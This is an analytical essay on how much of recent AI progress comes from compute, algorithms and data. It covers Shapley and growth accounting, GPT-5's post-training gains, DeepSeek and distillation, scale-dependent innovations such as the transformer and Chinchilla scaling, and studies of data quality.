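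Ho and colleagues say only that the Shapley analysis "weakly supports" the view that compute mattered more. Developers usually introduced better algorithms and bigger models at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The contrast with image recognition is also smaller than it looks, because Ho and colleagues count larger datasets as scaling in their language study, and counting them that way for images would give scaling 55% of the credit. Their study also covers only pre-training, so it gives algorithms no credit for improvements developers made after that stage.

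### Why there is no single correct share

Two formulas applied to the same models can give different shares because compute and software multiply each other. In the earlier example, a laboratory raised its compute tenfold while its software improved a hundredfold, so its effective compute rose from 1 unit to 1,000, a gain of 999. If the software gain would have been the same at any scale, more compute alone would have added 9 units and better software alone 99, while the remaining 891 required both.

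Suppose a laboratory uses 10 times as much compute and makes its algorithms 100 times as efficient, so that its effective compute rises from 1 unit to 1,000. Dividing the credit by logarithms gives compute a third. Shapley values calculated on the units themselves give it 45%, because they split equally the 891 units that depend on both improvements. Neither method is mistaken, and more data about the laboratory wouldn't show which is right, because the two improvements multiply, as a rectangle's width and height do to give its area.

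We can calculate how much of the laboratory's gain depended on each factor, but the shares add up to more than 100%. Without the extra compute, it would have lost 900 of the 999 units, or 90% of its gain. Without the better software, it would have lost 990, or 99%. It is therefore correct to say that most of the progress would have been lost without more chips, and also that most of it would have been lost without research.

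Much of the public dispute takes this form. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an essay from an AI safety organisation, argues that most progress in the preceding two years came from algorithms. Its reason is that a new model trained with the latest algorithms but only as much compute as GPT-4 wouldn't be that much worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's best reasoning models. This comparison removes only the extra training compute. To rank the two inputs, we would also need to know how good a model OpenAI could have made in 2025 with that year's compute and the algorithms of 2023. The thought experiment also takes the latest algorithms as given, although researchers found them by running experiments on a growing stock of chips.

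The same essay estimates algorithmic progress at a factor of about 4.5 a year and projects that training compute will grow by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Growth accounting with these rates credits compute with 45% of progress, a far more even split than "most progress" suggests.

The transformer illustrates this difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimate that it gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, but add that this could be too low if the transformer also made it possible to use much more compute productively. In that case, some of the progress credited to scaling happened because of an algorithm.

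### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

The accounting would matter less if one input had stood still while the other grew. A few releases came fairly close to that.

GPT-4.5, in early 2025, was mainly an increase in compute. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, puts its pre-training compute at about 10 times that of GPT-4. To estimate how much improvement to expect from this, tmychow drew a trend through eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months, so their software hardly differed. GPT-4.5 performed on the trend or slightly above it. Redwood Research, however, observed that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 didn't seem qualitatively much better than models trained on far less compute.

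These two judgements are compatible, because ten times the compute produces a fairly modest improvement on a smooth scaling curve. Neither model was a clean test of the effect of compute. Redwood Research suspects that OpenAI hadn't applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively, because it is inconvenient on such a large model. It also suspects that xAI's algorithms were somewhat worse than those of its main rivals.

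GPT-5 followed in August 2025. It did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search, even though Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this to better post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then new methods for training models to reason improved post-training so much that developers could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that used to cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train now cost $20 million to pre-train and still $2 million to post-train.

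So a change of method outweighed a large difference in training compute, which is good evidence that capability doesn't depend only on the size of the training run. Epoch AI's capabilities index shows a similar pattern more widely. It has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, even though the training compute of the best models grew slowly for much of that time.

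OpenAI's total computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, some of that model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total too.

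The saving was also partly a one-off. Post-training started at around 1% of the compute for a training run, so developers could multiply it many times over with little effect on the total. Epoch AI cites one estimate that they could scale it tenfold every four months. At that pace it goes from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, after which tripling post-training means doubling the total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of its GPT-6 models, so the prediction remains unchecked.

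OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in late 2026, gives the loss of its models after pre-training, measured on text kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. OpenAI chose the text itself, so these numbers aren't comparable with Chinchilla's. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5.

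The model with more pre-training compute stayed ahead of its successors on text prediction for a long time but soon fell behind on coding. Whether compute or algorithms seems to have mattered more in 2025 therefore depends on whether an analyst measures text prediction or coding.

The figures don't separate the contributions of compute and algorithms within pre-training, because a lower loss can come from more compute or from better use of it. When the loss barely moves for years, OpenAI has probably used its efficiency gains to make models smaller and cheaper. The steep improvement that began with GPT-5.3 is just as hard to divide. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute together, and only partly to automation. The curve itself may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it splits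 text into tokens after GPT-4, which may have affected the comparison, and thezvi mentions the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of software making up for a shortage of chips. Its R1 model seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months, apparently with less training compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took less than a hundredth of the training compute estimated for Grok 4, but that ratio would measure an efficiency gain only if the two models were equally capable and nothing else had helped DeepSeek's.

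Anson Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, finds DeepSeek's speed unsurprising if software efficiency improves severalfold a year. His best guess is tenfold a year, which would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 3 in six months. A company half a year behind could then match the leader with about a third of the compute and no special talent. If the improvement is threefold a year, the six-month factor is only 1.7, and DeepSeek's result would be more impressive. OpenAI has kept o1's training compute secret, so outsiders cannot say how much less DeepSeek used.

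Ho adds that DeepSeek may have relied on distillation, training its model partly on the outputs of a larger one. The usual figures count only the smaller model's compute, so an analyst who uses them credits software with a gain that partly depended on another company's chips. Ho also notes that distillation doesn't advance the frontier as other software gains do. A developer whose largest model used $10^{25}$ FLOP can make a copy that needs less compute, but can't use the copy to reach capabilities that the original lacked. Still, Ho cites an argument by Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, that distillation doesn't fully explain how Chinese companies have been catching up.

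DeepSeek's success would be catch-up progress even if it had used no distillation. It shows that a follower can get by with much less training compute than a leader uses. To learn whether a leader could also get by with less, we would have to see a frontier company keep its lead while its compute stayed constant, and there is no such case.

### Forecasts for slower compute growth

Since no frontier company has stopped adding compute, Whitfill and colleagues used a model to ask what would happen if growth slowed. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that efficiency $A$ improves according to

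$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is experiment compute, $\lambda$ is the payoff from having more of it, and $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. This rate can hold steady only if $A^{\beta}$ grows as fast as $E^{\lambda}$. In the long run, therefore,

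$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

where $g_A$ and $g_E$ are now growth rates of logarithms. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the rate $g$, effective compute grows at $(1+\lambda/\beta)\,g$. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon as well.

This model shows how little we can learn about causes from growth accounting. Whitfill and colleagues quote an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI, which would give software 49% of the credit under growth accounting. But in the model, software improves steadily only because experiment compute keeps growing. If that growth stopped, the growth rate of efficiency would fall towards zero. Growth accounting would give software the same 49% if software improved at the same speed without any help from experiment compute.

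The team based its forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which *The Information* reported in 2025. On these figures, compute grows at about the old rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them would come after the slowdown.

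The forecast depends on whether extra compute keeps producing the same proportional gain. The team checked this in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They drew a straight line on logarithmic axes for each combination of model family and benchmark, using the same slope for all of them. The lines fitted the 30 data points well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains levelled off a little at the highest levels of compute. When the team allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

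This check supports the link between training compute and the time horizon, but it doesn't test the more controversial assumption that experiment compute alone drives software progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. They also tried a version in which human researchers contribute, with OpenAI's staff growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, not much less than 50%. But this result depends on labour growing at a human pace. Automated researchers could multiply much faster, and how far they could make up for scarce experiments is disputed.

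When METR's researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they predicted that limits on compute would slow the horizon's growth somewhat, and that more investment in algorithms would partly make up for this. They also thought that automating AI research would speed up progress.

If that investment has to be experiment compute, a company like OpenAI has few places to find it. Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, so cancelling them all would have left about a tenth more for experiments. Serving customers took roughly half of its total compute in 2025. If OpenAI moved all of that to research, it would double its research budget once but lose its revenue.

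Growth in training compute may slow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x per year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024. Leading labs' computing power has grown faster than this because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend much more directly on total chip production. Longer training runs have also accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. If compute growth slowed and time horizons kept doubling at the old pace, the proportional model would be wrong. But AI may be doing much of the research by then, which would make it hard to tell whether software could have progressed without more compute all along or had only become able to.

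## Innovations whose benefit grows with compute

DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho finds this hard to believe because the two designs are so alike. Both are transformers, though DeepSeek-V3 has a different version of attention (the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another), encodes word order differently and uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks.

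Ho suggests two explanations. One is better training data. The other is that some methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

### How a gain can grow

A scale-dependent innovation is a method whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run. This happens when the new method's scaling law has a larger exponent than the old one's. Suppose the two losses are

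$$L_{\text{old}} = E + aC^{-\alpha} \qquad L_{\text{new}} = E + a'C^{-\alpha'}$$

where $E$ is the floor that no method can get below. If the new method with compute $C$ matches the old method with compute $C_{\text{old}}$, then $aC_{\text{old}}^{-\alpha} = a'C^{-\alpha'}$. Solving for $C_{\text{old}}$ and dividing by $C$ gives the gain:

$$G(C) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C} = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\alpha'/\alpha - 1}$$

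If the exponents are equal, $C$ cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is larger by 0.25, the gain grows as $C^{0.25}$, so 10,000 times as much compute makes the gain ten times larger. The gain can also start below 1, so a method that works very well in large runs can do worse than the old one in small runs.

### Looking for the missing gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for about a decade of language models. They started with ablations, in which they replaced one modern component of a small transformer with an older one and retrained the model. The transformer had only 3.6 million parameters. They measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could reach.

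| Newer component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Normalising (rescaling) the network's internal values before each layer instead of after | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

Even these modest gains didn't multiply when combined. If they had, four changes made to transformers since 2017 would together have given a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. When the switch to transformers from the LSTM, the older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, is included, the expected gain rises to 21.7-fold and the measured gain to 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than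 in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so testing one part at a time exaggerates how much each part improved.

They then added estimates from other studies for innovations they hadn't tested: 2-fold for mixture of experts, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times too small.

The team trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and transformers of up to about 29 million, at a range of sizes, to see whether scale could account for the rest. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A transformer with components from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so later changes to the transformer hardly affected the exponent.

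The team found a second gain that grows with compute, which comes from switching from Kaplan's division of compute between parameters and data to Chinchilla's. They estimated this gain without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law was correct and calculated how much worse a model would do under Kaplan's division. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 7-fold at $10^{23}$.

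Finally, they extrapolated everything to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

This is within a factor of 6.5 of the estimate they set out to explain. On this account, most of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of inventions came from two, whose benefit grew with the size of training runs.

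### How much rests on the extrapolation

The calculation is easy to reproduce with two measurements that Ho took from an earlier version of the paper. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26-fold at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If the gain follows a power law, its exponent is

$$\frac{\ln(26/6.3)}{\ln 30} \approx 0.42$$

At $10^{23}$ FLOP, which is $10^8$ times the first scale, the gain would be $6.3 \times (10^8)^{0.42}$, or roughly 14,000-fold.

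The two measurements are only a factor of 30 apart in compute, while the extrapolation goes to more than 3 million times the compute of the second. If the second gain had been 21-fold instead of 26-fold, the extrapolated gain would be about 4,000-fold, and if it had been 31-fold, about 35,000-fold. The latest version's exponents imply that the gain grows as $C^{0.39}$, which gives around 8,000-fold at $10^{23}$ FLOP.

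Gundlach and colleagues ran a similar test, raising and lowering the difference between the two exponents by 25% while keeping the loss they had measured at $10^{16}$ FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The estimate also changed between versions of the paper. The abstract presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gave 6,930-fold for the same period, about twice the latest figure.

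The share due to the two scale-dependent changes has been much more stable. MIT FutureTech, which did the research, put it at 91% when summarizing an early version that extrapolated to a somewhat larger scale. It was close to 90% in the conference version and is 88% now. So the claim that these two changes dominated the others in the study is more reliable than any figure for how much they contributed.

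The fitted curves give the transformer a 77-fold gain at the compute levels of 2017. The one rough check at this larger scale is in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which estimates a 20- to 50-fold gain from the results in the original transformer paper. In English-to-German translation, for example, a transformer trained with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP did better than an earlier system trained with $7.7 \times 10^{19}$. Translation is a different task and the older systems were built differently, but these results suggest that the gain kept growing well beyond 7.9-fold.

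The bigger worry is that the comparison may have been unfair to the LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. They also mention that later work traced Kaplan's mistaken scaling advice partly to the use of small models, and Gundlach's own models are far smaller than anything a company would train today. The experiments are too small to show "conclusively" that past progress favoured large scales, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper discussed below, says they do.

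### Evidence from other methods

Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts gives the same 2-fold gain at every scale. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the gain grows as a power of compute. They predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP for a design that activates about 3% of its experts for each token. To test this, they trained a model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The first did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. This confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows comes from the smaller models. If Tian and colleagues are right, scale-dependent changes account for even more than 88% of the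 overall gain.

Sanderson and colleagues tested directly whether the benefit of an invention depends on scale. They sorted inventions into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which should help at any scale. They then tried several of these inventions on nanoGPT, a small open version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss by the number the modified model needed.

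| Method | Expected type | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some of the others) | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention calculation are shared) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last two plus FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

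With more compute, the two compute-dependent methods went from harmful to almost neutral, which fits the prediction, although neither had begun to help. The compute-independent gains should have stayed about the same, but they fell, and the combined gain roughly halved. If the decline continued, little of the gain would be left at the scale of frontier models.

The experiments are suggestive at best, because two model sizes are too few to establish a trend and the results aren't fully consistent. In the larger model, sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the unmodified network (3.418 against 3.542). By the paper's definition, its gain should therefore be above 1, but the paper reports 0.964.

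### Reinforcement learning

Post-training seems to have scale-dependent methods too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on reinforcement learning, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. They fitted the share of problems it solved, $R$, with an S-shaped curve:

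$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the share solved at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $B$ is the steepness and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible improvement.

In one comparison, two ways of calculating the training signal had similar ceilings but different slopes, 2.01 and 1.77. If the ceilings are equal, the advantage of the steeper method grows as $C^{2.01/1.77 - 1}$, or about $C^{0.14}$. Ten times the compute then increases its advantage by about 37%, a much weaker effect than for transformers.

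Differences in the ceiling can matter far more. Using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of one recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. On the fitted curves, no amount of compute would get the less precise version to 0.55, so the compute-equivalent gain at that level is infinite. Other choices, such as letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, slowed early progress but led to a higher final score.

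These ceilings depend partly on the choice of curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually lies far beyond the compute most researchers can afford. A formula in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute without leveling off fits the observed range about as well. Khatri and colleagues also studied how performance changes as a given model undergoes more reinforcement learning, which is a different question from how a method's value changes with the size of the whole training effort.

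Post-training methods could still plausibly depend on model size, because a model needs to succeed some of the time before reinforcement learning has anything to strengthen, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains. Forethought thinks strong scale dependence is rather likely for these methods, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

Khatri and colleagues also found that a method's scale dependence can be detected without completing a full-sized run. They fitted curves to the first half of a run and predicted the second half well, including for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. However, predicting performance after a doubling of compute is much easier than predicting it after a millionfold increase.

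### Back to GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3

The switch from LSTMs to transformers can't explain the puzzle about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-2 was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency gains depend heavily on the choice of baseline. They imagine a series of transformers with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2-fold when the same models are compared with ordinary transformers, since they treat the benefit of mixture of experts as constant.

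A comparison of GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3 therefore includes only the later changes. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 18-fold for switching to Chinchilla's division of compute between model size and data, assuming that GPT-2's developers would otherwise have scaled it as Kaplan advised. If mixture of experts contributes a further factor of 10 and the other architectural changes a factor of 1.3, the total gain is a few hundred-fold. This is much more than small experiments would suggest, but thousands of times less than a million-fold. Either better data and post-training account for most of the difference, or software hasn't been improving tenfold a year for the whole period between the two models.

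### Was it really compute?

In Gundlach and colleagues' results, compute growth does not fully explain algorithmic progress, though they suggest that the regular growth of compute may drive measured progress more than the discovery of new methods does.

Together, the methods in their account give a gain of about 20-fold at $10^{16}$ FLOP and 3,360-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. If a developer starts at the smaller scale with the old methods and ends at the larger scale with the new ones, the total improvement is about 4.4 billion-fold, measured in the old methods' compute. More compute alone would have given 1.3 million-fold, and better methods alone 20-fold. The remaining factor of about 170 appears only when the developer has both.

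Measured in logarithms, compute alone accounts for a little under two-thirds of the improvement, methods alone for about a seventh, and the combination of the two for just under a quarter. Ordinary growth accounting has no combined share because it assumes that a method's gain is the same at every scale. When the gain grows with scale, part of the improvement can't be attributed to compute or methods alone, even in logarithms.

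Progress also depended on someone inventing the transformer. Without it, a developer with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP in 2023 would have needed 352 times as much compute to do as well, or about four more years of growth at the study's rate of 4.1 times a year. Testing the idea took little compute, since the transformer in the translation example used $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. The idea became much more valuable as compute grew.

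Algorithmic efficiency would also have improved more slowly if compute had not grown. Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of the study, in which the total gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold. With compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. The 13-month figure makes progress at fixed compute look steadier than it was, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from a single change, the switch to transformers.

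These calculations take the inventions as given, but compute may also affect which inventions people find. Forethought argues that scale makes good ideas easier to recognise. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, whereas in a small experiment a researcher might attribute the difference to poor tuning. If so, holding compute fixed would also have slowed discovery.

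*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers found methods that favour large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has tested this at a frontier company, so forecasts of runaway progress on fixed hardware have to rely on what researchers found while compute was growing.

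### Developers with little compute

A scale-dependent method helps a small developer less than a large one. Suppose one company has 1,000 times the compute of another and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. If the gain grows as $C^{0.39}$, the ratio of their effective compute rises from 1,000 to about 15,000. The smaller company is still better off than before, but by this measure it is further behind the larger one.

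Gundlach and colleagues draw the same conclusion from past progress. They find that algorithms brought a 20-fold gain at $10^{16}$ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement they credit to hardware over ten years. A developer who stayed at that scale would therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) seems to find the reverse. It estimates that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold, and that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measure how much improved methods help text prediction at a fixed small scale. The later study measures catch-up progress, and its 8,000-fold figure includes differences between companies and between individual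 models. Shared algorithmic progress accounts for only a factor of 7.5, while some companies need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

A small developer therefore benefits greatly if it can learn how the most efficient companies work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how low-budget developers catch up, concludes that scale-dependent methods wouldn't change its results, because these methods act like faster growth in compute spending. It presents secrecy as a greater concern, because catching up could slow substantially if leading companies keep their data and methods to themselves.

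Scale dependence also affects proposals to limit AI development by limiting compute. Forethought argues that a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than people had assumed, because some of the expected algorithmic progress wouldn't happen under the cap. This is reasonable, but developers under the $10^{24}$ FLOP cap it discusses could still use transformers and mixture of experts at a scale where both work very well. Sanderson and colleagues argue that restrictions on chips can't stop all progress, because some methods help small models too. Their experiments support this only weakly, since the combined gain from those methods had already fallen to 1.8-fold at 110 million parameters.

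## Better data, distillation and post-training

If DeepSeek-V3's methods are anywhere near a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, most of the difference must come from better data and post-training. Most estimates of software progress can't separate these from better algorithms, because they measure only the combined effect.

It matters whether a gain comes from better algorithms or better data, because the costs differ. Anyone who learns of a better training algorithm can keep using it for free. Some data improvements work the same way, but others require a developer to pay experts for each skill or run a large model to produce the text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists data improvements, including distillation, as a separate class and doesn't count much of post-training as an efficiency gain.

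### Millidge's argument for data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and that much of what they call algorithmic progress over the previous three years or so came from better data. In his experience, few purely algorithmic changes had a large effect. The main exception was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and even that depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

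Millidge's best example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. The two have almost the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 is far better. Llama 2 learned from mostly random web pages, while Qwen3 learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth. He thinks Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. If he's right, some of the measured efficiency gain came from focusing the training data on what benchmarks measure, and wouldn't appear on other tasks.

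Qwen3's training data was also larger than Llama 2's, and more tokens mean more compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence. He proposes training old and new model recipes on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small version of this test. The team took one public model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of them with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks instead of by loss, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text.

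| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

The combined total, calculated from the yearly rate, is much less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the first two rows, so the savings overlap. The team describes the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in scores don't necessarily multiply as compute savings. Data accounts for more of the gain whichever change the calculation makes first. Starting with newer data gives 12-fold and leaves 1.25-fold for the recipe, while starting with a newer recipe gives 3.7-fold and leaves about 4-fold for data.

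This supports Millidge's claim for small models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used nearly 400,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and careful filtering may matter less at that scale. A small model has little capacity to spare for bad text. A frontier model needs so much text that strict filtering would force its developer to repeat the same pages dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, more mixed collection. The team also thinks newer model recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which small runs can't show.

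How much a dataset appears to help also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than an older collection of ordinary web pages, probably because little of that material helps with general multiple-choice questions in English. The choice of benchmark may also explain why Gundlach and colleagues credited better datasets with only a 3-fold gain. They were trying to explain progress in text prediction, and data that helps with exam questions doesn't necessarily help a model predict ordinary text.

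Anson Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, thinks data explains most of the gains that architecture can't, and finds Millidge's case strongest on synthetic data and distillation. But he isn't convinced that the explanation works quantitatively, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. On the other hand, models had improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than methods that help mainly in larger runs.

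### Adding the teacher back

Filtering web text is the data improvement that most resembles an algorithm, because once someone has worked out a good filter, others can easily copy it, though they all select from the same limited stock of pages. Distillation, by contrast, needs a larger model, the teacher, before a smaller one, the student, can learn. In the strict sense, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. People also use the word for training on text the teacher generated.

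The standard example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, cut the model from 110 million parameters to 66 million. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on a set of nine language tasks, 97% of BERT's 79.5. Ho cites the 97% figure and also says DistilBERT needed only 3% of BERT's training compute, which would be a thirty- to forty-fold gain.

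The 3% figure is doubtful. Sanh and colleagues compare their compute only with that of RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. DistilBERT used 8 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. That is 2.9% of the 24,576 chip-hours RoBERTa used (1,024 chips for a day), so the two famous percentages probably compare DistilBERT with different models. DistilBERT also started with half of BERT's layers. Starting from random parameters instead lowered its score by 3.69 points, more than the gap between DistilBERT and BERT.

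Even if the 3% were right, it would count the student's compute and leave out the teacher's. Suppose the teacher took 100 units of compute and the student 3, and ignore the small difference in quality. The usual method reports a gain of $100/3$, or about 33-fold. But a developer who starts with nothing has to spend 103 units to get the student, which is more than the teacher alone would have cost. If the developer makes $n$ students from the same teacher, the gain for each is

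$$G = \frac{100}{3 + 100/n}$$

The gain is 7.7-fold with ten students and 25-fold with a hundred. The method is the same in every case, so the gain depends on how many students share the teacher's compute.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beats ordinary training when the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to a certain amount of student compute. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is better. They also found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student, because the student can't imitate it well.

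The teacher also uses compute when it writes. A model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token, compared with six to train on one. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, it uses about 20 operations per student parameter to write each token, and the student uses about 6 to train on it. Counting only the student's training would therefore miss more than three-quarters of the compute, even excluding the compute used to train the teacher. Developers can reduce the teacher's share by training the student on the same text more than once.

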